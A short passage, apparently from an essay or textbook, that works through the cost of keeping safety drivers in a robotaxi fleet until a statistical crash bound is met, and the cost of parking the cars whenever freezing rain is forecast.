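A more cautious operator might keep its safety drivers until the reweighted bound falls to $10^{-6}$. This would take about 400,000 more snowy miles, or 2.7 million miles at the city's usual mix. At 25 miles per hour, the operator would pay for about 107,000 hours of supervision. If the true rate were $10^{-7}$, those hours would prevent at most 0.3 injury crashes. Driving the extra miles somewhere snowier would cut the cost considerably.

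Monitoring for failures would help little in freezing rain. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers a mile in under two and a half minutes, so in the worst case most of the fleet would crash before anyone could respond. Parking the cars whenever forecasters predict freezing rain would avoid this. Even if there were twenty forecasts for every real storm, and each forecast stopped the cars for nine hours, the operator would lose only about 0.2% of its service time.
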